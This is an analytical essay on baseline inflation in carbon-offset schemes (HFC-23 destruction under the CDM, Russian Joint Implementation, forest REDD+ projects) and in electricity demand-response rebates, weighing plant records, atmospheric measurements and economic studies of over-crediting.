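The cut-off was the lowest ratio of three years, so a plant that changed nothing would normally exceed it, and a ratio above it isn't suspicious in itself. But most plants exceeded it by surprisingly little. Project 306, the Changshu 3F plant in China, had a cut-off of 2.88% and had run above that in 2002, 2003 and 2004. According to its design document, the plant would probably destroy more HFC-23 than it could claim, as an "extra contribution to the global environment". Once the project began, the ratio fell to 2.90% in 2007 and stayed at 2.89% for the next three years.

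Changshu 3F produced less waste per tonne than before it joined the scheme, but stopped reducing it when further reductions would have earned it fewer credits. This is good evidence that operators could control the ratio closely, but weaker evidence that they produced more waste than they would have without the scheme, because the ratio might have stayed above 2.88% if nobody had paid them.

Two other plants give more direct evidence. The Changshu Haike plant in China (project 1105) and the Quimobásicos plant in Mexico (project 151) each used up a year's output allowance early and kept producing HCFC-22, so neither could earn credits for an entire monitoring period, whatever its waste ratio. Both had much lower waste ratios during that period than when they could claim credits. At Changshu Haike, the ratio averaged 1.1% from December 2008 to April 2009, although HCFC-22 output was within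 its usual range.

The comparison resembles an experiment because the same plant made the same product with and without an incentive to produce waste. If Changshu Haike would have run at 1.1% all year without the scheme, only 129 of the 192 credits it could claim per tonne of HCFC-22 under its 1.64% cut-off were justified. About a third of its credits would then have been for destroying waste it would not otherwise have produced. The plant could not earn credits for waste above 1.64%, which the Environmental Investigation Agency overlooks when it claims that the plant earned around twice the credits it should have.

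*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011), published in *Climate Policy*, similarly found that plants generated significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for destroying it. It concluded that the claimed reductions "may partly not be real". The article also relies on data from the registered projects, so it isn't independent confirmation of the CDM Watch request, but the analysis held up well enough for an academic journal to publish it.

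### Output that stopped at the limit

The output records show that operators responded to the second limit. Many plants produced almost exactly as much HCFC-22 each year as they could claim credits for, or a few per cent more. Project 767, a plant at a Chinese chemical research institute, made about 15 to 20 tonnes a day until it reached its limit. It then slowed down, stopped in April 2008, and resumed production on 1 May, the first day of the next crediting year.

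The Board's advisers did their own review of the records and found that twelve plants stopped production on reaching the limit, two produced less and six produced more. They thought plants that produced up to the limit might have made less HCFC-22 without the credits. They did not accuse anyone of manipulation, but they recommended further investigation, including into whether operators were adjusting their equipment to raise the waste ratio.

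A plant could have made the extra HCFC-22 only for the credits and released it, but CDM Watch thought this unlikely because the gas had a market price. Carbon Market Watch argues in *REV0186*, a supplement to the revision request, that the extra output displaced production elsewhere. Around 2010, about a third of the world's HCFC-22 came from industrialised countries, a third from CDM plants and a third from other plants in developing countries.

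Suppose a CDM plant with a 3% waste ratio makes one tonne of product that another factory would otherwise have made, and earns 351 credits for destroying the waste. If the other factory would have released waste at the same 3% ratio, all 351 credits represent real reductions. If its ratio was 2%, only 234 do. If it already destroyed all its waste, none do, even though the CDM plant destroyed every tonne it reported. Many factories in industrialised countries already destroyed much of their waste.

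Chinese HCFC-22 prices are consistent with production subsidised by credits. CDM Watch cites a trade magazine's report that the price fell from 15,000 to 8,000 yuan a tonne in 2008, a record low, while raw materials became more expensive. Two factories told the magazine that production was not profitable at that price. But the United States was about to ban imports of appliances containing HCFC-22, and a financial crisis was under way, so credits may have been only one cause of the fall.

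### Was there inflation in the reference period?

Critics doubted these projects before there was plant-by-plant evidence. The legal scholar Michael Wara examined two important classes of CDM project in *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential* (2008), and later economists cite him for questioning early on whether the HFC-23 reductions would have happened anyway. An obvious suspicion is that plants raised their output or waste ratios during the reference period to get a higher ceiling.

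There is little sign that plants inflated their waste ratios. The plants' average was about 3.2% over the period, above the 3% ceiling, so many of them had nothing to gain from a higher ratio. The ratio at Shandong Dongyue, a Chinese plant that could have gained, fell from 2.59% in 2002 to 2.47% and then 2.37%. At Quimobásicos it stayed close to 2.5%, and at Changshu Haike it went from 1.87% to 1.64% and back to 1.84%. CDM Watch picked these three because their ratios were low, so they may not be typical.

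Raising output would have been easier, and harder to distinguish from ordinary growth. HCFC-22 production in developing countries rose from 117,000 tonnes in 2000 to 542,000 in 2008. In a growing industry, the last of three years will usually have the highest output, whether or not anyone is planning for credits. When members of the Board delayed credits for five HFC-23 projects in August 2010, they asked the owners for monthly production and sales figures since 2000. Any owner whose output had grown faster than the market had to explain why this should not count as "inflating the baseline".

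The records are stronger evidence of what plants did during the crediting period than of what they did before it. Plants kept their waste ratios near the highest level that earned credits, and many timed their production to match the output limit.

### Innocent explanations and the World Bank's defence

The unusually low ratios at the two plants could have had ordinary causes, such as a new catalyst or a change in how hard the plants ran their equipment during the months without credits. Output at Changshu Haike was normal, which counts against a change in load, but the monitoring reports do not rule out a catalyst change. The 163 reports include only two such periods, but the ratio fell in both, so an unrelated cause would have had to coincide with the loss of credits twice.

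Better measurement may partly explain the steady ratios. During the reference period, a plant without direct readings could make a rough estimate of its waste from the chemicals it had bought and used. Under AM0001, two flow meters measured the gas continuously. Some of the earlier variation may therefore have been measurement error. But better meters would not explain why eleven plants with different cut-offs each settled at or just above its own cut-off.

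The production stops may also have an innocent explanation, since factories need maintenance and a manager would sensibly schedule it for weeks when production earned no credits. In that case the scheme changed the timing of the stops but not the year's output. This could account for a month's shutdown at project 767, though a plant that runs each year only until its credits are used up is at least setting its output by the scheme.

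The World Bank defended the projects in August 2010, five days after the Board asked its advisers to investigate. The Bank had contracted to buy about 129 million credits from two of the plants, Changshu 3F and Jiangsu Meilan, for €775 million. The Environmental Investigation Agency quotes three of the Bank's arguments to rebut them.

One of the Bank's explanations for why so many plants stopped near the limit was that they were operating close to their technical capacity. This is plausible for plants that ran at full capacity in their best reference year, because their limit and capacity would be almost equal. It fits project 767 less well, since that plant stood idle for weeks and resumed production when its allowance resumed. The Bank published no monthly production figures to support its claim.

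The Bank also argued that income from credits did not exceed income from HCFC-22. That depends on the year and on whether one counts the tax. At an HFC-23 to HCFC-22 ratio of 2.88% and €8 a credit, a Chinese plant kept about €943 after tax per tonne of HCFC-22. This is less than the 2010 HCFC-22 price of €1,626 but more than the 2009 price of about €813. Even where the Bank was right, its comparison doesn't measure the incentive to cut waste, because the credits an operator would lose by cutting waste are worth many times more than the chemicals she would save.

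The Bank also claimed that plants outside the CDM were less efficient, with an average waste ratio of 3.7%. That figure came from scientists who estimated global HFC-23 emissions from atmospheric measurements, subtracted what industrialised countries reported, and divided the rest by the output of non-CDM plants. CDM Watch recalculated it with a different team's emissions estimate and got 2.86%. The method also assumes that CDM plants released no HFC-23, although some appear to have released the part they couldn't claim credits for. Even an accurate average for other plants would not show how Changshu Haike would have run without credits.

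Campaigners, on the other hand, overstate the problem. The Environmental Investigation Agency calculates that half to two-thirds of the credits were illegitimate because a modern, well-run plant can reach an HFC-23 ratio of 1% to 1.4%. This assumes that, without the credits, every plant would have matched the best achievable ratio. But the CDM plants averaged more than 3% before they earned any credits, even though their owners already had a reason to save chemicals. The average was falling, and some plants would probably have improved in time, but there is no good reason to think all of them would have reached best practice at once.

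Some plants also destroyed HFC-23 above the cut-off without earning credits for it. The scheme therefore under-credited some real cuts and over-credited others, and the plant records alone do not show which effect was larger.

### Calel's objection

Schneider proposed a much stricter baseline, which would remove most of the reward for producing extra waste. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, Calel (2011) praises the evidence but argues that the underlying problem is the Board's inability to refuse credits. He makes the argument with a two-step game in which a developer decides whether to start production, and the Board then decides whether to issue credits for cleaning up the waste.

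Suppose a new HCFC-22 line would emit 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and a device costing 50 would cut this to 5. Without credits, the developer would lose 100 on the line and would rather invest in a business that emits nothing. Credits for the 95 tonnes avoided, at 10 each, would bring in 950, for a profit of 800. The Board knows that the line exists only because of the credits, and would prefer that she didn't build it. But once it is built, it will emit 100 tonnes if the Board refuses credits and only 5 if it issues them. The Board therefore issues them, and the developer builds because she expects this.

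If the Board can't keep its commitments, it won't stick to a lower ratio either. Calel would rather take such projects out of the carbon market and pay for HFC-23 destruction directly from an international fund, an option Schneider also raises.

Two of Calel's assumptions are open to question. He assumes that the Board counts only the plant's own emissions, but a buyer will use the 95 credits to emit 95 tonnes elsewhere. The total is then 100 tonnes either way, so the Board has no climate reason to grant the credits. He also assumes that the line keeps running after a refusal. The records suggest that some plants would have stopped, since twelve stopped when their credits ran out.

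The Board had in fact already refused some projects. From version 3 onwards it excluded HCFC-22 plants without a sufficient operating history, and it still excluded them in 2010, though their untreated waste continued to reach the atmosphere. This is hard to square with a Board that always gives in. (It later cut the ratio to 1% as well.)

### Russian plants and adipic acid

Joint Implementation was Kyoto's scheme for projects in countries that had their own emissions targets, such as Russia. Host countries could approve projects and issue credits themselves, and they issued 97% of the scheme's credits without international oversight. A host had to cancel one national emissions allowance for each credit, which should have discouraged it from issuing false ones. But Russia had far more allowances than it needed, because its industry had collapsed when the Soviet Union broke up, so it lost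 almost nothing by cancelling them.

Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied four Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), a greenhouse gas that factories make for electrical equipment, generating some waste in the process. Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, reports that three of the projects dropped safeguards meant to protect the quality of the credits, and that the fourth never had any. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that in 2011 three large projects removed the safeguards from their project documents and raised gas production to unprecedented levels.

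*Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, a *Nature* article reprinted in *Scientific American*, reports that waste SF6 at the HaloPolymer plant in Perm equaled 2% of useful SF6 output before the plant could earn credits and 16.9% between 2008 and 2010. If 2% was still the natural rate, the credits caused almost nine-tenths of the waste in those years.

The increase came before the safeguards were removed in 2011, so their removal cannot have caused it. The SF6 line may have been the project that never had safeguards, but neither Yeo nor the *Nature* reporter identifies that project.

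Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received between 28 and 33 million excess credits. Yeo reports that the four projects generated 54 million credits in total, so by Schneider's estimate more than half would be excess. The Russian evidence is stronger than the Chinese in one respect, because waste rose far above each plant's past level without a matching rise in useful output. At Changshu 3F, by contrast, waste fell to the cut-off and stayed there. HaloPolymer did not respond when *Nature* asked for comment on either plant.

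These plants are an extreme case, but Joint Implementation performed poorly overall. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) concluded in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* that about three-quarters of the scheme's credits were unlikely to represent additional reductions. Most of those credits came from other kinds of project, so the figure does not measure baseline inflation.

Plants making adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon, may have collected excess credits without raising their waste ratios. Making the acid releases nitrous oxide, another potent greenhouse gas, and the CDM gave some plants credits for destroying it. Production appears to have moved to these plants from plants outside the scheme. If a factory that already destroyed its nitrous oxide without credits loses an order to a CDM plant, emissions don't fall, but the CDM plant earns credits for the waste from that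 order. An auditor who checked only the CDM plant would find accurate meters, a normal waste ratio and a plausible rise in sales. She would also need the production records of competitors that had never joined the scheme to detect the problem.

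## Independent estimates: how large the real cuts were

HFC-23 plants earned credits for destroying waste that might never have existed otherwise, but they also destroyed some waste without earning credits for it. In *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) tried to compare the two effects by reconstructing the counterfactual for 12 plants, 11 in China and one in Mexico. These plants accounted for about 84% of the HFC-23 emissions expected from plants in the CDM. In the scenario on which they base their conclusion, the over-crediting and under-crediting cancel almost exactly.

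### Twelve plants without the scheme

The estimate starts from each plant's HFC-23 emissions in 2002, before anyone had proposed the crediting rule. Nothing an owner did in 2003 or 2004 to raise her baseline can affect it. The economists project these emissions forward at an assumed growth rate, which gives a counterfactual $C$ for every year to 2013. Because burning destroys nearly all the gas, they set actual emissions at zero. Each plant's baseline $B$ then splits the year's reductions as follows:

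$$\text{real and credited} = \min(B, C)$$
$$\text{over-credited} = \max(B - C,\,0), \qquad \text{under-credited} = \max(C - B,\,0)$$

Suppose two plants each have a baseline of 300 tonnes, and without the scheme the first would have emitted 260 tonnes and the second 350. If both cut their emissions to zero, the scheme credits 600 tonnes, 40 too many for the first plant and 50 too few for the second. The real cut is 610 tonnes, so emissions are 10 tonnes lower than without the scheme, even after buyers have used every credit.

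The growth rates come from Archie McCulloch, a specialist in HFC-23 emissions. The high scenario uses his 2005 projection for developing countries, and the low scenario uses a version of it in which all plants gradually install burners without being paid. For the middle scenario, he suggested that a single plant might raise its emissions by 25% over five years by improving maintenance and removing bottlenecks. The table gives the results for the plants' actual baselines, in tonnes of HFC-23 over 2006 to 2013.

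| Scenario | Assumed emissions without the scheme | Real and credited | Real but not credited | Credited but not real | Net change in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Rise by a third, then fall to half the 2002 level by 2013 | 30,043 | 3,507 | 11,484 | +7,977 (+118 Mt CO2e) |
| Middle | Rise by a quarter to 2007, then stay flat | 35,601 | 5,941 | 5,926 | −15 (−0.2 Mt) |
| High | Nearly triple by 2013 | 41,339 | 34,187 | 187 | −34,000 (−503 Mt) |

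The paper's headline range is wider, from an increase of 147 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent to a decrease of 555 million. The increase also assumes that two plants, project 767 and Quimobásicos, would have emitted no HFC-23 without credits, which the economists call unlikely. The decrease is for an idealised scheme in which nobody inflated a baseline, so it doesn't estimate what the real scheme achieved.

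### How inflated baselines could do little net harm

Munnings and colleagues accept that owners had the chance to inflate their baselines and that some probably did. They cite Wara's calculation that HCFC-22 output at seven plants grew by 25% a year during the reference period, compared with a projected 16.5% for developing countries as a whole.

Any inflation was probably in output, since the waste ratios again show little sign of it. Only three of the 12 plants had a higher ratio in 2004 than in 2003, and the lowest-year rule or the 3% ceiling kept all three from benefiting.

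The rule's cautious waste ratio instead pushed baselines down, as did an output limit that stayed fixed through years when a plant might have grown. A baseline that is too low usually drives participants out, but HFC-23 plants stayed in the scheme. Destroying the gas cost so little compared with the price of a credit that an owner who destroyed 350 tonnes but received credits for only 300 still made a very good profit. The 50 uncredited tonnes could then offset someone else's manufactured saving. The economists warn that this may not hold for projects with higher costs.

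Inflation can do harm even when the net effect is near zero. By the paper's estimates for the middle scenario, perverse incentives eliminated nearly all of the benefit that the cautious rules would have delivered. The modelled net cut is 5,129 tonnes of HFC-23 (about 76 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent) without those incentives, but 15 tonnes of HFC-23 with the actual baselines.

### How much rests on the assumed growth

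The net change is total credits minus total counterfactual emissions, which in the middle scenario is 41,527 tonnes minus 41,542. Because these numbers are large and nearly equal, a small error in either can greatly change the result, and the counterfactual is a guess. If the plants would have emitted 10% less than assumed, the result rises by about 4,150 tonnes, which means the projects raised emissions by about 61 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

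Project 193, in China, accounts for 3,483 of the 5,941 under-credited tonnes. The other 11 plants together show a net increase of 3,468 tonnes, or 51 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Project 193's contribution is so large because the projection builds on emissions in 2002, when the plant's waste ratio was 5.80%, by far the worst of the twelve. By 2004 the ratio had fallen to 4.06%. Assuming the plant would have kept to the 2004 ratio removes roughly 2,200 tonnes of its uncredited reductions, enough to turn the middle scenario into net over-crediting.

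The over-crediting is just as concentrated, with Project 11 and Changshu 3F accounting for two-thirds of it. Changshu 3F's waste ratio fell from 3.62% to 2.88% over the reference period, so its baseline could exceed the projection only if its output had risen by more than half in two years. The model treats all growth above the assumed 4.6% a year as excess. That excess may include both baseline inflation and real expansion by a refrigerant maker in a booming market.

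The high and low scenarios are less believable than the middle one. The high scenario applies industry-wide growth rates to existing plants, although much of that growth came from new factories. The low scenario assumes that owners would have bought and run burners without being paid to, although the economists knew of no plant in a developing country that had done so outside the CDM.

The middle scenario may also be too high, because it starts from 2002 and Schneider found lower waste in later periods without credits. At Changshu Haike, the waste ratio was 1.1% in one of these periods, against 1.87% in 2002. Neither figure reflects a reward for making waste, but the projection uses the earlier one. If the later one is more accurate, the estimate of 668 over-credited tonnes at the plant is too low.

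The paper converts each tonne of HFC-23 into 14,800 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, a later estimate of the gas's warming effect, but buyers could emit only the 11,700 tonnes that the scheme credited. Counted that way, the middle scenario becomes a net cut of about 129 million tonnes, and even the low scenario shows a slight net cut. This gain comes from the scheme's outdated conversion rate and would have existed even with perfect baselines.

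The economists conclude that bans on HFC-23 credits were probably unfounded if they rested only on the claim that the projects cut emissions by far less than the credits they sold. That seems too strong, because the sign of their result depends on one plant's 2002 records. But the study does make it hard to sustain the campaigners' estimate that half to two-thirds of the credits were illegitimate, since about 86% of the credits are real in its middle scenario and about two-thirds in its worst case.

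### HFC-23 in the atmosphere

Atmospheric chemists can estimate global HFC-23 emissions without company records. The gas is so long-lived that nearly everything factories release accumulates in the atmosphere. Five remote stations, in places such as western Ireland and Tasmania, measure its concentration, and chemists use a model of how air mixes between latitudes to convert the yearly rise into tonnes emitted.

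Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, report that HFC-23 emissions fell from 13.3 thousand tonnes in 2006 to 9.6 thousand in 2009. They attribute the fall to both the CDM and cuts in developed countries. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, written for the parties to the Montreal Protocol, found that measured emissions differed from those expected from reports by an average of only 0.7 thousand tonnes a year between 1995 and 2014.

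This is good evidence that the plants burned the gas they claimed to burn, but not that they needed to produce it. A plant that makes ten extra tonnes of waste and burns all ten releases the same amount as a plant that never made them, so atmospheric measurements can confirm the actual level $A$ but not the baseline or the counterfactual. Monitoring stations would therefore detect fraud in the destruction records, but not the kind of inflation critics suspected at Changshu Haike.

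The period after the credits stopped is more informative. Credited destruction peaked at 9.0 thousand tonnes in 2011 and fell to zero by the end of 2014. Stanley and colleagues calculate that global emissions in 2014 would have been about 20.8 thousand tonnes if every plant in the developing world had released its waste, and about 11.8 thousand if the credited plants had kept burning at their peak rate. Measured emissions were 14.5 thousand tonnes. They infer that some but not all owners switched off their burners, and that new factories added waste that nobody destroyed.

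Indian producers could legally release the gas from the end of their CDM projects in 2013 until October 2016, and aircraft measurements in the summer of 2016 suggest that a substantial fraction of their waste was going into the air. Some owners who already had a working burner apparently stopped using it once nobody paid them, so they seem unlikely to have bought one unprompted. This counts against the low scenario of Munnings and colleagues.

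Plants may also have made less waste once it stopped earning credits, which would be a sign of earlier inflation. This could explain at most part of the low 2014 figure. To account for the whole shortfall, the waste ratio would have had to fall by about a third across all developing-country plants, including those that had never joined the scheme.

### Reported destruction since 2015

From 2015, governments replaced the credits with their own programmes. China reported destroying 45% of its HFC-23 in 2015, 93% in 2016 and 98% in 2017, and India ordered its producers to burn all of theirs from October 2016. These measures should have cut emissions to 2.4 thousand tonnes by 2017. Stanley and colleagues found that emissions that year were 12.5 thousand tonnes higher than that, and that they rose to 15.9 thousand tonnes in 2018.

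Adam, Western and colleagues (2024) extended the measurements in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*. The amendment, which took effect in 2019, requires countries to destroy by-product HFC-23 as far as practicable. Emissions peaked at 17.3 thousand tonnes that year and fell to about 14 thousand in 2023. Data from a station on Jeju Island in South Korea also gave an estimate for eastern China alone, which averaged 5.1 thousand tonnes a year from 2021 to 2023. This was only slightly less than the 5.8 thousand tonnes emitted in 2015, although China's reported destruction rate had reached 99.8%.

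Montzka and colleagues estimate that the global gap between measured and reported emissions was 11.4 to 12.8 thousand tonnes in 2023. Eastern China's emissions above the total reported for all of China account for about 40% of the gap. Known sources other than HCFC-22 production are too small to explain the gap, and chemical reactions in the atmosphere add less than 0.22 thousand tonnes. Much of the remainder is unexplained because no station can measure emissions from countries such as India and Russia well enough. The panel doesn't say whether companies overstated what they destroyed or an unknown source is responsible.

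Xu Bijiu, a Chinese vice-minister for ecology and environment, said that China destroyed 17,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year over the past five years (陈, 2026, *China übertrifft Ziele zur Eindämmung von Treibhausgasen*). China generated about 19,200 tonnes in 2023, so destruction at that rate would leave 2,200 tonnes nationwide. The measurements show about 5,600 tonnes coming from eastern China alone. If all of that was waste from HCFC-22 production, China can have destroyed or used at most 13,600 tonnes that year. That limit still allows for a lot of real destruction, which is consistent with the panel's view that some of the reported destruction took place.

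None of this is evidence of baseline inflation, since the mismatch appeared after the CDM credits had ended. If companies did overstate how much gas they destroyed, they misreported their actual emissions, not their baseline. The mismatch does show how far official figures can diverge from atmospheric measurements once the detailed checking that came with the credits is gone.

### Forests: the baseline as a forecast

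The operator of a refrigerant plant can weigh its waste, but the owner of a forest project has to forecast how much forest other people would clear without the project, often over the next ten years. Researchers can later check the forecast against what happened to similar forest that had no project.

One way to do this is the synthetic control method. Researchers gather many unprotected areas and give each a weight $w_j$, with the weights adding up to 1, so that the weighted mixture resembles the project before it began, both in past deforestation and in features such as slope and distance to roads. The counterfactual for each later year $t$ is the deforestation of the same mixture:

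$$C_t = \sum_j w_j D_{j,t}$$

Suppose a project area lost 0.5% of its forest each year before the project began. Over the same period, one unprotected area lost 0.2% a year and another lost 0.8%, so their average matches the project area. After the project begins, the two unprotected areas lose 0.1% and 0.5% a year, which gives an estimated loss of 0.3% for the project area without the project. The project area loses 0.25%, so the real reduction is 0.05 percentage points. If the developer had forecast a loss of 1%, it collects credits for a reduction of 0.75 points.

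Thales West, Jan Börner and colleagues applied the method to 12 projects in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (2020). Deforestation was consistently higher in the projects' baselines than in the synthetic controls, partly because it fell across the whole Brazilian Amazon in the projects' early years, as the government tightened enforcement. A developer who extrapolated from the years before that fall would have set the baseline too high without intending to, so that part of the gap is error by the definitions used here.

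West and colleagues returned to the subject in 2023 with *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, which covered 26 project sites in six countries. Most had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the others had reduced it by much less than claimed. For the 18 projects with enough public information, West and colleagues estimated that only 5.4 million of 89 million expected credits, about 6%, corresponded to real reductions.

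Verra, the organisation that certifies most credits of this kind, objected that such comparisons miss the local causes of deforestation. A forest next to a planned road may look the same on a map of slopes and distances as one with no road planned nearby. Edward Mitchard and colleagues, in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023), argued that the 2023 study used unsuitable satellite data, matched projects poorly with their controls, and made calculation errors that biased it against finding an effect.

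The objection about data has some merit, because global maps of tree loss can miss small clearings. But if they miss the same share inside and outside a project, the estimated reduction shrinks by only that share. To explain a gap as large as 6% versus 100%, the maps would have to miss about fifteen of every sixteen cleared hectares. Unequal errors could distort the estimate more, as could poor matches between project and comparison areas. Later work by Swinfield and colleagues gives a better answer on matching, since its methods held up in tests on simulated landscapes.

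Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2022) compared 40 forest carbon projects with matched patches of forest elsewhere and found that deforestation was 47% lower in the projects over their first five years. Critics therefore go too far when they say the projects achieve nothing. But projects that reduce deforestation can still be heavily over-credited. If a forest would have lost 0.4% a year and a project halves that to 0.2%, a baseline of 1% earns the project credits for 0.8 percentage points, and three-quarters of those credits represent no real reduction.

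Most of this inflation, if it is inflation, comes from the choice of method. A forest baseline can be raised without cutting down any trees, and the farmers and loggers whose clearing is used to calculate it may never have heard of carbon credits.

Benedict Probst and colleagues (2024) combined such studies in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*. Their review covers about a fifth of all credits issued, drawing on 14 studies of 2,346 projects and 51 studies of similar interventions that earned no credits. They estimate that less than 16% of the credits they examined were real reductions. The share was 11% for cookstoves, 16% for destroying SF6, 25% for avoided deforestation and 68% for HFC-23, while wind power and improved forest management showed no statistically significant reductions. Schneider and West are among the co-authors, so the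 review is not fully independent of the work it summarises. HFC-23 projects had the highest share of real reductions even though they had the most notorious incentive to manufacture savings. Burning the gas was cheap and clearly worth paying for, and the dispute is about the last part of the baseline, whereas the whole baseline is wrong for a wind farm that its owner would have built anyway.

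## Electricity rebates: models, a field experiment and enforcement cases

Under demand response, a grid operator pays customers to use less electricity when power is scarce, which may be cheaper than paying generators to produce more. A customer's baseline may cover a single afternoon, whereas a forest project's may have to last ten years. The US Federal Trade Commission, in its *Comment of the Federal Trade Commission* (2010), suggests thinking of customers as having rights to power, so that a customer who inflates her baseline acquires rights to power she was never going to use.

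Operators usually calculate a customer's baseline from recent meter readings, so customers get a new baseline every few weeks and have many chances to learn how the rule works.

### How operators calculate usual use

Operators typically set a customer's baseline by averaging the customer's use in the same hour on recent days when they did not ask for cuts. They leave out days when they did, called event days, because customers may have been cutting back. *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (Wang and Tang, 2020) lists the weekday rules of three US operators. PJM, whose grid includes the Philadelphia area, averages the four highest-use days of the last five non-event weekdays. New York's operator averages the highest five of the last ten, and California's averages all ten.

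Suppose a workshop normally uses 10 kWh in the relevant hour, but on one ordinary day its owner leaves machines running and uses 20. At a retail price of $0.15 per kWh, the wasted 10 kWh cost her $1.50. The table shows how much this raises her baseline and how high the rebate must be for her to recover the $1.50 from a single event.

| Operator | Weekday rule | Baseline after one day at 20 kWh | Break-even rebate per kWh |
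|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | Highest 4 of 5 days | 12.5 kWh | $0.60 |
| New York | Highest 5 of 10 days | 12 kWh | $0.75 |
| California | All 10 days | 11 kWh | $1.50 |

If the operator calls three events while that day still counts, the break-even rebates fall to a third of these figures.

Wang and Tang model a customer who plans over many days without knowing which will have events. They prove that, to maximize her payoff, she will use at least as much as she otherwise would on ordinary days and no more than she otherwise would on event days. They also show that she cuts her use during an event only if her baseline is high enough. Suppose she normally uses 10 kWh and could get by on 6, but the discomfort would outweigh her bill savings by $1. If the rebate is $0.50 for each kWh below her baseline, a baseline of 10 earns her $2 for the cut. With a baseline of 8 she breaks even, and with a baseline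 of 7 she ignores the event. Setting the baseline too low therefore loses real cuts, while setting it above 10 makes the operator pay more for the same 4 kWh.

### Raising use just before an event

A ten-day average is too low on the first day of a heatwave, which is when the operator most needs cuts. California's method therefore adjusts the average for conditions on the day, as Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs*:

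$$B = \bar{b} \times \frac{q}{b_0}$$

Here $\bar{b}$ is the customer's average use during the event hours on ten similar days without events. The adjustment compares $q$, her use a couple of hours before today's event, with $b_0$, her average use at that time on the same ten days. The operator limits the adjustment to 20% in either direction.

This gives the customer a quick way to raise her baseline. In Muthirayan and colleagues' example, electricity costs $0.15 per kWh, and customers value the use they would give up at between $0.30 and $1.30 per kWh. A customer who cuts back also saves the retail price, so the rebate needed to persuade her is her valuation minus $0.15, which is at least $0.15. Each kWh she wastes before the event costs her $0.15 and adds one kWh to her baseline, which earns her at least $0.15 in rebates. Nearly every customer profits from this, so each raises her use until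 she reaches the 20% cap.

Suppose a customer would normally use 5 kWh both before and during the event, and the rebate is $0.50 per kWh saved. If she uses 6 kWh beforehand, she spends an extra $0.15 and her baseline rises to 6. Muthirayan and colleagues assume that she then uses nothing during the event, so the operator pays her $3.00 instead of $2.50, or 20% more. The overpayment is proportionally larger for a smaller cut. If she only reduces her use from 5 kWh to 4, she should receive $0.50 but collects $1.00.

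The argument assumes that the customer knows an event is coming before the adjustment hours end. It also assumes that the extra electricity is worthless to her, which isn't always true. A household might cool its rooms early so that it can switch off the air conditioning during the event. Its baseline would rise as much as that of a household that wasted the power, and meter readings could not distinguish the two. Muthirayan and colleagues show what a customer would gain under these assumptions, but have no data on what Californian customers did.

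### The Anaheim experiment

In *Residential Customer Response to Real-time Pricing* (2007), the economist Frank Wolak analyzed an experiment with 123 residential customers of the public utility in Anaheim, California, which ran from 1 June to 14 October 2005. On days that the utility declared critical, households in the treatment group earned a rebate for using less electricity than a reference level during peak hours. Wolak compared their use with that of a control group, allowing for fixed differences between households and for conditions that affected everyone on a given day.

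The treatment group used an average of 12% less electricity than the control group during peak hours on critical days, and the difference was larger on hotter days. Wolak found no significant difference between the groups on the day before or after a critical day, so households showed little sign of moving their electricity use to a neighbouring day.

But much of the estimated reduction came from the treatment group using more than the control group on non-critical days. Suppose control households use 10 kWh in peak hours every day, while treated households use 10.8 kWh on non-critical days and 9.6 kWh on critical ones. Treated households cut their use by 1.2 kWh on critical days, but they use only 0.4 kWh less than the control group. The other 0.8 kWh is the extra electricity they used on non-critical days.

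Treated households may have used more electricity on ordinary days to raise their reference level, as the models predict. But with so few households, the groups may also have differed from the start, and households that always ran more air conditioning would have had more to switch off. The pattern is consistent with baseline inflation, but it doesn't prove that any household had worked out the rule.

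The utility paid rebates on almost seven times the reduction that Wolak estimated, so about six of every seven rebated kWh were not reductions caused by the critical days. If part of his estimate reflects customers' use falling back from an inflated level, the share of rebated kWh that were real reductions was even smaller. Wolak concludes that the method for setting the reference level was much too generous.

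A generous rule can cause much of the overpayment without any strategic behaviour, particularly when the utility pays for low use but never charges for high use. Suppose a household has a correct baseline of 10 kWh and uses 8 kWh on half of the critical days and 12 kWh on the others, depending on who is at home. It collects a rebate on 2 kWh on each low-use day without changing its behaviour. Wang and Tang cite an earlier case study of a peak-rebate programme in which inaccurate baselines alone cost the utility at least half its revenue. Spurlock and Jin report that even the best of the common baseline methods, a weather-adjusted average of the recent days with the highest use, gives biased results when checked against randomised trials.

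### Baselines that rose with experience

If customers inflate their baselines on purpose, they should get better at it with practice. Chen and Kleit (2016), in *Money for Nothing*, tested this with records of 71 participants near Philadelphia, including colleges, hospitals and businesses, from January 2010 to August 2011. The participants offered PJM reductions at a price, and PJM accepted the cheapest offers first. Their average baseline rose 15% over the period, while peak demand in the area rose only 1% to 2%.

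The 15% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because many small participants left during the first winter, which may have raised the average. Following the same participants over time is a better test, and Chen and Kleit found that a participant's baseline rose by about 0.9 kWh for each additional hour in which PJM had called on it. At the average experience of about 900 hours, this comes to roughly 800 kWh, or 7% of the average baseline.

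They could not see how much electricity participants used when PJM wasn't calling on them, so they could not observe waste directly. A hospital that opened a new wing would also have had a rising baseline and more hours of experience.

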